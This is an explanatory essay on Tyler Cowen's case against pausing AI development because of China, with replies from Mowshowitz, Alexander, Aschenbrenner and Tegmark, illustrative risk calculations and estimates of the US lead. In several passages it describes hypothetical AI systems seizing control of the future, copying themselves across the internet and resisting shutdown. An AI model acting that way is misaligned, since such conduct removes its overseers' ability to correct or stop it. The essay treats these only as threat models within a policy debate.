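# Tyler Cowen's China argument against an AI pause, and the replies to it

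## What Cowen argued, and what he was arguing against

Tyler Cowen is an American economist and a professor at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Since March 2023 he has argued that the United States should not pause developing artificial intelligence (AI). He says that AI is coming anyway, that American leadership in it is worth keeping, and that no international agreement to slow down is available.

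Cowen disagrees with people who worry about existential risk from AI, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They think companies are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to make those systems pursue the goals their makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Many of them want to slow or stop work on frontier AI, which includes the most capable general models at a given time and the effort to build stronger ones. China matters to this debate because Chinese companies are the closest rivals to American ones, and a country that stops while its rival continues may fall behind.

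### The open letter

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier as its newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

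The open letter's request was narrower than its title suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published nine days later, explained that the halt could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. Products already on the market could stay there, and most research could continue. Only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models at all. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them. It conceded that the governance it wanted would take longer than six months to build.

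### Unilateral pause, mutual pause, pacing

A unilateral pause is a halt to frontier AI development by one country or its companies, whatever others do. A mutual pause binds both the United States and China, and ideally everyone else. The letter calls for something like a mutual pause, since the pause is meant to include all key actors. But the institute addressed it to companies and offered no way to bring in a Chinese lab that declined. If only the American labs had complied, the pause would have been unilateral. Cowen and his critics often have different versions in mind, which explains much of their disagreement.

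Pacing, a later and milder idea, means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

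*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the signatories' explanations. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He and others want to avoid the jump in speed that could follow once AI systems do the research themselves. The methods under discussion include a minimum share of computing power for safety work, deliberate gaps between model generations, and a rule that a lab must make a documented case for a system's safety.

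*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the leading labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, so that China would not catch up in the meantime.

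The unilateral pause also has defenders. In the discussion that Zvi Mowshowitz gathered in August 2026, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier lab should be working on capabilities at all. He thought the danger was great enough that stopping was right for each lab by itself, and that one lab's stopping would make it easier for the rest. In his view, the labs were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by carrying on whatever the others do. Mowshowitz did not agree that things had reached the point where each lab should stop, though he said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

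### The essay of March 2023

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, set out the whole case in about a thousand words. He first posted the essay on his blog on 27 March, and The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it that May. He does not mention the open letter. He argues against people who predict a high degree of existential risk, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists. He raises the question of a halt only towards the end, as something a reader might ask. Cowen did not number his premises, but they are roughly as follows.

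1. **The calm of recent decades is ending anyway.** Nearly all living Americans have known only two conditions, American hegemony with relative physical safety, and the absence of "truly radical technological change". AI ends the second, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the first. Standing still is therefore not among the options.
2. **Nobody can predict the results of a radical technology beyond the short term.** Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would bring, which included the scientific revolution and, on Cowen's telling, the Wars of Religion and Mao's Red Book. Anyone redoing world history would still take the press "in a heartbeat".
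3. **AI could extend American hegemony "just a bit more".** Americans lead in AI now, and Cowen calls this factor critically important. He puts it beside other benefits, such as cheap and plentiful intelligence and help against other existential risks.
4. **Waiting means a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.**
5. **International cooperation is not available.** Governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

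From these he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Cowen does not explain what a "more Chinese" alignment problem would be. He most likely means that someone will have to work out how to control very capable AI, and that if Americans wait, it will be Chinese developers, working under a government with its own idea of what the systems should be aligned to.

The second premise is Cowen's answer to the pessimists. His position, which he calls radical agnosticism, is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He thinks clever people come to believe otherwise because destroying is easier than creating, which makes it easier to tell a story in which everything ends than to describe a changed world coherently. In his view, people grow gloomier the longer they argue about the future from a blank slate, and they mistake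 their fluency for an ability to predict.

Cowen himself raises an obvious objection, that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers with his first premise, that the uncertainty is coming whether or not anyone builds AI. For him, the question is therefore whether "we at least get something for our trouble".

Cowen's essay gives the most space to the claim that the calm is ending, but this is a fairly weak argument against a pause. A reader can accept that radical change is coming and still want it to come over twenty years rather than five. The claim does rule out keeping the world as it was in 1995 forever, but the institute had not asked for that.

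Cooperation matters far more. If the United States and China could agree to stop together, and each could verify that the other had stopped, both could wait without either gaining on the other, and no "more Chinese" version would arrive in the meantime. The premises about China and hegemony would then lose most of their force. So Cowen's case against a mutual pause relies heavily on a single sentence about trade, the UN and Ukraine. Those examples show that international institutions are weak, but they do not bear directly on whether two rivals might strike a narrow bargain about something they both fear.

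Cowen's argument is stronger against a unilateral pause, but a pause would leave the problem to China only if China could catch up, or nearly catch up, before it ended. That depends on how far ahead American AI is and how long the pause lasts, and Cowen gives no figure for either. The institute had denied that six months would be enough for China to catch up. The argument has even more difficulty with pacing, because a country that slows down a little may keep most of its lead.

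The conclusion also needs the premise about unpredictability, because that premise is Cowen's reason for not counting the danger of AI itself. If any sufficiently powerful AI, whoever built it, had a large and known chance of killing everyone, American leadership would be a poor reason to hurry. Cowen replies that nobody can know such a thing, a step that the blogger Scott Alexander has called a fallacy. The premise also creates a problem for Cowen's own argument, because the claim that AI will prolong American hegemony is itself a forecast about the effects of a radical technology. Cowen does allow that people can predict the short term, imperfectly, and he writes only of a "potential promise". But if the medium term is too unpredictable for Yudkowsky's forecast, it is also too unpredictable for anyone to count on AI prolonging American hegemony.

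Near the end of the essay, Cowen asks what kind of civilisation turns away from the challenge of more intelligence, and whether such a society might perish with or without AI. This is more an appeal to character than a premise, and his argument doesn't depend on it, though it probably explains some of the essay's confident tone.

Cowen writes that he favours constructive safety work on alignment, as he does the improvement of any other technology, and that he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. But he objects to halting AI development and to what a halt would require of government. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) posted a summary of his appearance that May on the economics podcast EconTalk. According to the summary, he thinks the worriers have yet to make a convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that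 is far from certain.

### The column against the letter

A week after the essay, Cowen criticised the letter itself in a Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023). He argued that a slowdown would achieve very little, while politicising AI development, damaging national security and perhaps driving talent out of some of America's most innovative companies. Most of his points concern the immediate practical effects of a pause, and the column contains hardly any philosophy of history.

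His first worry is that merely announcing a voluntary pause would draw in regulators and Congress, perhaps with investigations. He warned that without an agreed test for restarting work, politicians could polarise the issue and extend the delay indefinitely. This looks like his best point against the letter as written. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is a standard of proof with no test, and the institute admitted that its reforms would outlast the six months, which gives a sceptic good reason to expect an extension.

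In the part of the column that he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause*, Cowen also considered countries other than China. If the United States, their most important ally, stopped work on AI, Israel or Japan might build their own models. The pause would then have spread the technology to more countries, which its advocates were trying to prevent. This assumes that the United States pauses alone. The institute could answer that an Israeli or Japanese lab training at that scale would be a "key actor" and so covered by the halt. But the institute had no way to make anyone halt, so the objection still depends on whether governments can cooperate.

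Cowen's remaining objection was that a six-month pause would hurt a young company with an experiment under way and no product yet, and so entrench the incumbents. He asked what would happen if that company was working on better alignment methods or a cure for cancer. This objection doesn't fit the letter's actual terms. The institute wanted to stop only the training of models beyond GPT-4, which a small company far from a working product could not have afforded. If anything, that would have held back the leaders and let smaller firms narrow the gap. The objection is stronger against a pause that Congress went on to broaden, which is the kind of expansion he expected.

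Cowen kept to this position as governments began to act. He wrote *New laws to regulate AI would be premature* in the autumn of 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the Senate held a closed forum at which Cowen spoke.

### What he said about China in 2026

Cowen's March 2023 essay does not contain the phrase "we must beat China", one shorthand for his case, and by 2026 he was saying something close to the opposite. In February of that year, he appeared on The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), a podcast hosted by Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who had run national security policy in the Biden White House. "We're not going to beat China in this competition," he told them, and China would probably not beat the United States either. He expected a stalemate, with two major AI networks and other countries choosing between them. The terms were still unsettled,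 including who controls Taiwan and the South China Sea.

On AI in particular, he thought Chinese models would most likely stay about a year behind American ones while China stayed ahead in energy. The energy lead might matter more than the lead in models. Big leads are hard to keep because the technology spreads and Chinese companies distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' output. He estimated a 10% chance that the Chinese Communist Party would reject AI as too subversive, leaving the United States far ahead.

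Sullivan then asked about a theory, popular among strategists, that the first country to pass some threshold of capability gains a decisive advantage. Cowen did not believe it. He expects AI to remain "a bit of a messy slog" that needs people to steer and implement it. Even if the theory were right, he said, the winner would get a lead of two or three years, as the United States did with the atom bomb, and Americans tend not to use such leads. China would catch up, and the two countries would be back where they started, but with greater destructive power.

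Cowen had favoured export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, when the government introduced them, and he would not remove them now. But he thought their value "inevitably decays" and expected little from them over the next few years. He was happy if they had already gained some time, since "limited gains are better than no gains".

These answers are in some tension with the 2023 essay. If a lead is a brief window in which the United States would do "not that much", losing it to a pause would harm the country less than the essay implies. Cowen could reply that falling behind is worse than failing to get further ahead. He did tell Sullivan and Finer that a world in which China had the edge in AI would make him "extremely uncomfortable", though he added that China might also cure cancer for everyone.

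The podcast episode takes its title from another, more fundamental claim, that the smartest AI systems have what Cowen calls a Western soul because most good writing on the internet and in books is Western. He describes their character as roughly that of a kindly, centre-left American polymath, and thinks it hard to make them very different "without making them much stupider". Chinese models take on the same character from their training data and from the American models they distil. If people in China consult such a system for advice, Cowen said, that is arguably the biggest soft-power win in human history.

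If he is right, a Chinese lead would produce systems less Chinese than the phrase "more Chinese" suggests, and the fourth premise would lose some of its force. But the Chinese state could still use a model with a Western manner in a laboratory or an army, and soft power does not decide who controls Taiwan.

Cowen had shifted a little on cooperation. He now expected the United States and China to work together over the medium term against third parties, such as terrorist groups or troublemaking middle powers. They would do so as rivals on not very friendly terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. He did not suggest that the two countries would agree to restrain themselves.

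### Companies, governments and the arms race

In March 2026 a public fight between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over the military's use of the company's models prompted Cowen to write about who should control AI in the United States. In posts on Marginal Revolution (2026) he wrote that he trusted private companies with strong AI more than he trusted the government under any administration. But he did not want the government shut out, because a government that feels it has no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He preferred the existing arrangement, in which the companies keep the national security agencies informed and behave well for fear of formal rules. He wrote that the country had "stayed ahead of China, without major catastrophes" under this arrangement, though he doubted that the arrangement could last.

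Cowen's fullest statement from this period is "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", his column of 15 March for The Free Press. Its subtitle says that a government may be tempted to slow AI but that America's enemies will not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that the AI companies would become part of a government-led security project, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centres. Cowen thought either course would make the United States lose the race, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026).

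Cowen opposes nationalising AI because he thinks private companies are better organised to build it. The Manhattan Project built the atom bomb from the top down, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, a far more statist country. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, more than any government will pay, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. TBPN Digest reports that he sees arms races as a constant feature of modern history. He argues that space weapons, hypersonic missiles and lasers would have posed comparable threats without AI.

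Cowen is less comfortable with American power at the end of the column than he was in his 2023 essay, where he treated more American hegemony as a plain benefit of going ahead with AI. In the passage he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He means the United States, and gives Vietnam as the example. He still wants the United States to lead, but he wants something to restrain it. His remedy is what he admits is an inconsistent mixture of fast technological progress, capitalism and careful military procurement, with a dash of the anti-war left of the 1960s and 70s.

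In a keynote that New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) publicised in June, Cowen said he expected AI to raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, though he also called it "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

Later in 2026 Cowen tried a different argument, challenging people who worry about AI to name the investments that follow from their view. Presumably he thinks people who really believe something about the future should invest accordingly. Matthew Yglesias responded on 10 September in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He found it "a little embarrassing" for the safety side that its view is not easier to distinguish from optimism about AI. But he blamed the optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why these people do not act as if the world were doomed. One weakness of Cowen's test is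 that someone who thinks AI will be powerful and dangerous has much the same reasons to buy chip-makers' shares as someone who thinks it will be powerful and good, and no asset pays out after an extinction.

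## The reply that he leaves out the danger of the technology itself

The first people to reply to Cowen's essay attacked him for leaving out the danger of AI itself. Most of them shared his enthusiasm for technology and economic growth, and one shared his worry about China. But they thought the danger was large, and that its size affects how much a lead in AI is worth.

### Mowshowitz's reply to the essay

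Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay almost line by line within days. He agreed with much of it. He thinks the printing press and nearly every other invention of the past ten thousand years were good, and he expected great things from GPT-4. He disagrees with Cowen about AI systems that become more capable than people. A press or a steam engine extends what people can do, but people still decide how to use it. A system that is smarter and faster than its makers, and that can copy itself, may end up making the decisions. We can therefore infer little about such a system from the good record of earlier inventions.

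Cowen had also asked how well anyone could have predicted the effects of fire. Rather well in outline, Mowshowitz replied. An early observer could have guessed that humans with fire would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much that other animals valued. That forecast is right without being specific. Mowshowitz makes his forecast about AI at the same level of detail, in roughly these steps:

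1. Someone will give a very capable system an ambitious goal. Developers were already turning GPT-4 into agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves.
2. For almost any ambitious goal, the most reliable method is to take control of the future, if the system is able to.
3. Most of what such a system might then do with the world would be bad for humans. The world suits people now because people, the most intelligent things in it, have been arranging it to suit themselves.

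Mowshowitz thinks most scenarios end in disaster, and that survival, rather than extinction, is the specific outcome that needs explaining. If he is right, uncertainty counts against Cowen, because someone with no idea what a superior intelligence would want has little reason to expect it to want what humans want.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Developers train models on human writing and then adjust their behaviour, so they are not picking minds at random from everything possible. Cowen later claimed that the best models have the character of a kindly American polymath, which is in effect an argument that the selection is far from random. Mowshowitz expects the safety methods that work on today's models to fail "at exactly the worst possible time", once the systems are powerful enough. That is also a forecast, and his reply to Cowen does little to defend it.

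He doubted that cooperation with China was hopeless, and said that treating it as hopeless would make the race faster and less safe. He also doubted that China could do more than imitate American AI, a judgement that looks worse now that Chinese companies are the closest rivals to American ones.

His other point does not depend on any view about China. Even if Cowen is right that China will build the technology if America does not, that has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is. Mowshowitz gave an example, using figures he said he did not endorse, in which everyone dies with 50% probability if America builds AGI quickly and with 75% probability if China builds it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) In that case, he said, racing might be the lesser evil, and Americans should perhaps do it "with heavy hearts". But they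 should say that the risk is 50%, and not treat it as "undefined and therefore almost zero".

This is probably the most useful part of the reply, because it holds even if all the forecasts in the reply are wrong. A reader can agree with everything Cowen says about China and still want to know how much danger he is accepting in exchange for the lead.

### What Mowshowitz expected from a pause

Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic about the pause than his reply to Cowen might suggest. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he welcomed the Future of Life Institute's letter but thought a six-month pause would have almost no direct effect, because labs could keep collecting data, refining existing models and building products on them. A lab that trained its next model six months late could build almost six months of extra progress into it. He therefore doubted that OpenAI would lose its lead,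 and he didn't think the next model was likely to be an existential threat.

He hoped a pause would give labs practice in cooperating, making it easier for them to stop together again when more was at stake. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody expects anyone else to coordinate. He also thought the letter was right to target the training of frontier models. Training is the easiest stage to restrict because it is slow and expensive and takes a lot of specialised equipment, whereas a small group can build on a model once it exists.

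He saw several limits:

- **Overhang.** If a halt lasts long enough, better chips pile up unused, and whoever resumes first may make a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. He did not think six months was long enough for this to matter.
- **The lead.** A longer pause might cost the leading lab its position, especially if the pause did not hold.
- **Enforcement.** A ban that governments enforced over years would need measures he compared to "extreme dystopian nightmares", and he had no idea how to avoid them.
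- **The burden of proof.** The letter's signatories wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive. He thought this came close to a ban, and would have asked only for certainty that developers could contain the system and that it posed no existential risk.

Cowen worried that a temporary pause would become permanent. Mowshowitz replied that the pause was not a government programme and needed the agreement of at most four organisations, but this overlooked the letter's fallback, which was a government moratorium. His answer to the complaint that the letter lacked a full plan was better. He said that people can call for a ceasefire without first settling future trade agreements.

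### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander was ruder in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He then looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

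The first candidate is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that this one won't. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than people. None of the hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. A more intelligent human-like species has succeeded another about a dozen times, and according to Alexander it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. Cowen had given no reason to prefer the comparison with inventions.

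The second is that there are many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium, and anyone who lists a hundred such stories can get the chance of death down to 1%. A longer list would lower it further, so counting stories does not measure the risk. The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, and took that as a reason to relax.

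He estimated a 33% chance of human extinction from AI, without showing how he reached that figure, and asked Cowen for a number. He also claimed that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That is hard to reconcile with his second argument, because splitting the future into "extinction" and "everything else" and giving each 50% is another way of counting stories. His demand for a number is stronger without that rule, because anyone who says a danger is too small to change a decision must have some idea how small it is.

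Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation" and complained that it left out history, China and his point that AI is happening anyway. The complaint about China was fair, since Alexander had not discussed it. Cowen added that nobody can make AI much safer before seeing more of its progress, which is a reasonable argument against stopping early. He also said Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty.

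That term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as at roulette, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for any odds. This distinction supports the best defence of Cowen. On this reading, he thinks nobody can attach a useful probability to extinction or any other long-run result, so he relies on historical judgement instead. He would then not be claiming that AI is safe, and asking him for a percentage would miss his point.

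The defence works better for Cowen's reply than for his essay. In the essay he said that all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely" and called existential risk "a distant possibility", which are rough probabilities even without figures. Also, when people don't know the odds, one common rule is to guard against the worst outcome, which here would favour caution. To get from "nobody knows" to "take the plunge", Cowen needs his other premises, that AI is coming anyway and that waiting helps China. Alexander's label is therefore unfair to the argument as a whole, but it does fit the step where Cowen leaves out the danger.

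### Aschenbrenner: stay ahead and keep control

At least one of Cowen's critics shared his concern about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), wrote that "the United States must beat China on AI" and supported export controls on chips. Cowen had already praised Aschenbrenner's writing on alignment in the same list of links where he attacked Alexander.

Aschenbrenner took up Cowen's request for historical reasoning. He expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, since whoever has it could set the equivalent of 100 million of the world's smartest researchers to work on, say, a bioweapon. He drew two lessons from the twentieth century. The first was that free countries should not let a totalitarian country get this weapon first, because they had only narrowly defeated totalitarian countries before. The second was that whoever owns such a weapon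 must be able to control it, because the nuclear powers came close to destroying the world by accident, once because early warning systems picked up stray geese. He thought nobody yet knew how to control AGI.

He proposed a crash programme for alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. He compared the AI debate to the one over covid, in which people argued about how much to lock down while vaccines offered a way out of the choice. His programme would fund billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers, with private money if the government was not capable of running it. Meanwhile, independent auditors would test new models. If they found that a model could help build bioweapons, or could copy itself across the internet and resist shutdown, the lab would not release it until it passed safety checks.

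He rejected a six-month pause at that time because he thought the labs would use it to prepare bigger training runs, and that there was too little alignment research to benefit from the extra months. The United States also had only a limited lead over China, which it could give up only once, and he wanted to save it until tests showed an imminent danger.

He also doubted treaties. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little. When the permitted level is close to zero, or the technology is moving fast, a country that cheats can overtake the others, and he thought this applied to AI.

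Aschenbrenner put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, which he called "still scary high". He also reminded Cowen that a year earlier Cowen had said forecasts that AGI might come soon made his head hurt. Many of the people who had been right about the speed of progress, including the founders of Anthropic, were now worried about control. Their forecasting record is some evidence that AI is more predictable than Cowen says, though being right about how fast models improve does not show that someone is right about whether they will kill people.

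Aschenbrenner's plan uses America's lead to buy time for alignment research, which is supposed to make the race safe. That works only if the research succeeds. In September 2026, more than three years after Aschenbrenner's reply, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% in the same post, which Smith (2026) quotes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

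### Tegmark: a race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, expects that half to arrive too late. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked a plan that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had described. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they need to keep up, and use its advantage to persuade other countries to support it. Tegmark expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety.

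Tegmark calls the AGI race a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He reasons that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He thinks companies have mostly trained their models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

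He would develop what he calls tool AI at full speed, meaning controllable systems for specific goals, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Governments would forbid AGI until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors have to. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such a rule out of self-interest, since neither government wants a domestic company to build something that overthrows it. Once both had done so, they would have a shared reason to press other countries to follow. His plan therefore doesn't have to begin with a treaty, which makes Cowen's remarks about the WTO and the UN less damaging to it.

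The strength of this reply depends on how likely loss of control is, and on whether governments believe the risk. If loss of control is nearly certain no matter who builds AGI, each country is right to stop whatever the other does. If the chance is 50% with a careful builder and 75% with a careless one, a government may still prefer to build AGI itself. Aschenbrenner puts the chance at 5%, which gives him a reason to want both speed and safety work. He and Tegmark disagree more about how hard it is to keep control of AGI than about China.

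### How the size of the risk changes the answer

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. These figures are opinions, and Cowen could reply that asking more people doesn't help if none of them can predict the future. But the survey makes it hard to dismiss the danger as something only a few bloggers worry about.

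An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the size of the risk matters. Suppose survival is worth 1 with the United States ahead or under a mutual slowdown that holds, and 0.5 with China ahead, while extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is 50% if America races and 75% if China builds first, which are figures Mowshowitz mentioned without endorsing, and assume it is 20% under a slowdown that holds.

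Racing then scores 0.5, and a slowdown that holds scores 0.8. If the slowdown fails and China builds first, there is a 25% chance of survival in a world worth half as much, which scores 0.125. Trying for a slowdown beats racing when the chance of success is greater than (*R* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*), where *R* is the score for racing, *H* the score for a slowdown that holds and *F* the score for one that fails. Here that threshold is 0.375 / 0.675, or about 56%.

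The second row of the table uses the same risks, but a failed attempt is assumed only to reduce the American lead, which gives a score of 0.45. The third row uses lower risks of 5% if America races, 10% if China builds first and 2% under a slowdown that holds. As in the first row, China is assumed to build first if the attempt fails.

| Case | Racing | Slowdown holds | Slowdown fails | Chance of success needed |
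|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, failure lets China build first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.125 | about 56% |
| High risk, failure only trims the US lead | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | about 14% |
| Low risk, failure lets China build first | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.45 | about 94% |

In the low-risk case, a successful slowdown improves on racing by only 0.03, while a failed one loses 0.5, so a slowdown is worth trying only if success is almost assured. In the high-risk case, a success gains ten times as much, and whether to try depends mainly on how much a failure would lose. The chance of success needed to justify trying falls from 56% to 14% if the United States would still be ahead after a failure.

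The value of 0.5 for a world with China ahead is a moral and political judgement, and readers will disagree about it. In the first row, the required chance rises to about 63% if that world is worth nothing, and falls to about 45% if it is worth as much as one with America ahead. A view close to Tegmark's changes the result far more. If the risk is 95% whoever builds AGI, and the first row's other assumptions are unchanged, the chance required for a slowdown to be worth trying falls to about 3%.

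Cowen could accept all three rows of the table and still want to race if he thought the chance of a successful slowdown was below 14%. His conclusion would then rest on his claim that cooperation is unavailable, and no longer on his claim that nobody can estimate the danger. Someone who gave a slowdown one chance in three of succeeding would race in the first and third rows and try for the slowdown in the second. At the higher level of risk, that person's choice depends on whether a failed attempt would give China the lead or only narrow America's.

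## Would slowing down cost the United States its lead?

Whether a failed slowdown would put China ahead depends on the size of the American lead and how quickly a slowdown would use it up. Alexander called the basic problem "burning timeline in a race" in *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 Astral Codex Ten survey of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. If America pauses and China does not, America ends the pause where it began, but China has caught up. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause as written.

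Some people in that debate preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause, which deliberately uses up the lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years and still finish first. Alignment researchers could study the most advanced models in the meantime. A single leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement. But as Alexander said, nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is.

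If progress is steady and China's pace doesn't change, a six-month halt shortens the US lead by six months. A year at half speed also shortens it by six months, and a year at four-fifths speed shortens it by 2.4 months.

### How large the lead is

Most measurements of the US lead over China compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that American companies sell access to. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the size of the lead.

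*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind at its release a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at their releases.

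The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Cowen guessed about a year.

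A six-month halt would therefore last twice as long as the lead on Raschka's measure, and would use up most or all of the lead on Wang's. As Raschka mentions, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which weakens all the measurements of open models. The private models matter most if the worry is that AI will soon build better AI.

The lead in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models, is much larger. Wang says the United States has about seven times China's capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which implies a similar ratio. They also report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would reach today's American level in a little over two years.

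So the lead is a matter of months in models and years in compute, mostly because ideas spread more easily than chips. A Chinese lab can read published methods, train on an American model's output or steal secrets, and so reach a known result with fewer resources than the first lab needed. Companies also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model. The United States therefore seems to have almost no room to slow down if the lead is measured in models, but plenty if it is measured in compute.

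### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, Alexander started from a tenfold American lead in compute and asked how much safety rules would reduce it. The American bills then under discussion would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

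He estimated that such tests would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the figure to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With the total at 2%, a country that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size.

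Export controls matter far more by Alexander's figures. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about 2. He also thought safety rules might help America in the race, because making labs secure their models against escape also makes the models harder for Chinese spies to steal.

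Rohit Krishnan agreed with nearly all of these points but rejected the conclusion, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argued that compliance hurts a company much more by slowing it down than by adding expense. Facebook's 2,000 or so legal staff are about 2.5% of its employees, but he thought they slow the business by far more than that. He also doubted Alexander's claim that China is content to follow a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories and weapons. The head of DeepSeek says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly once it decides something matters.

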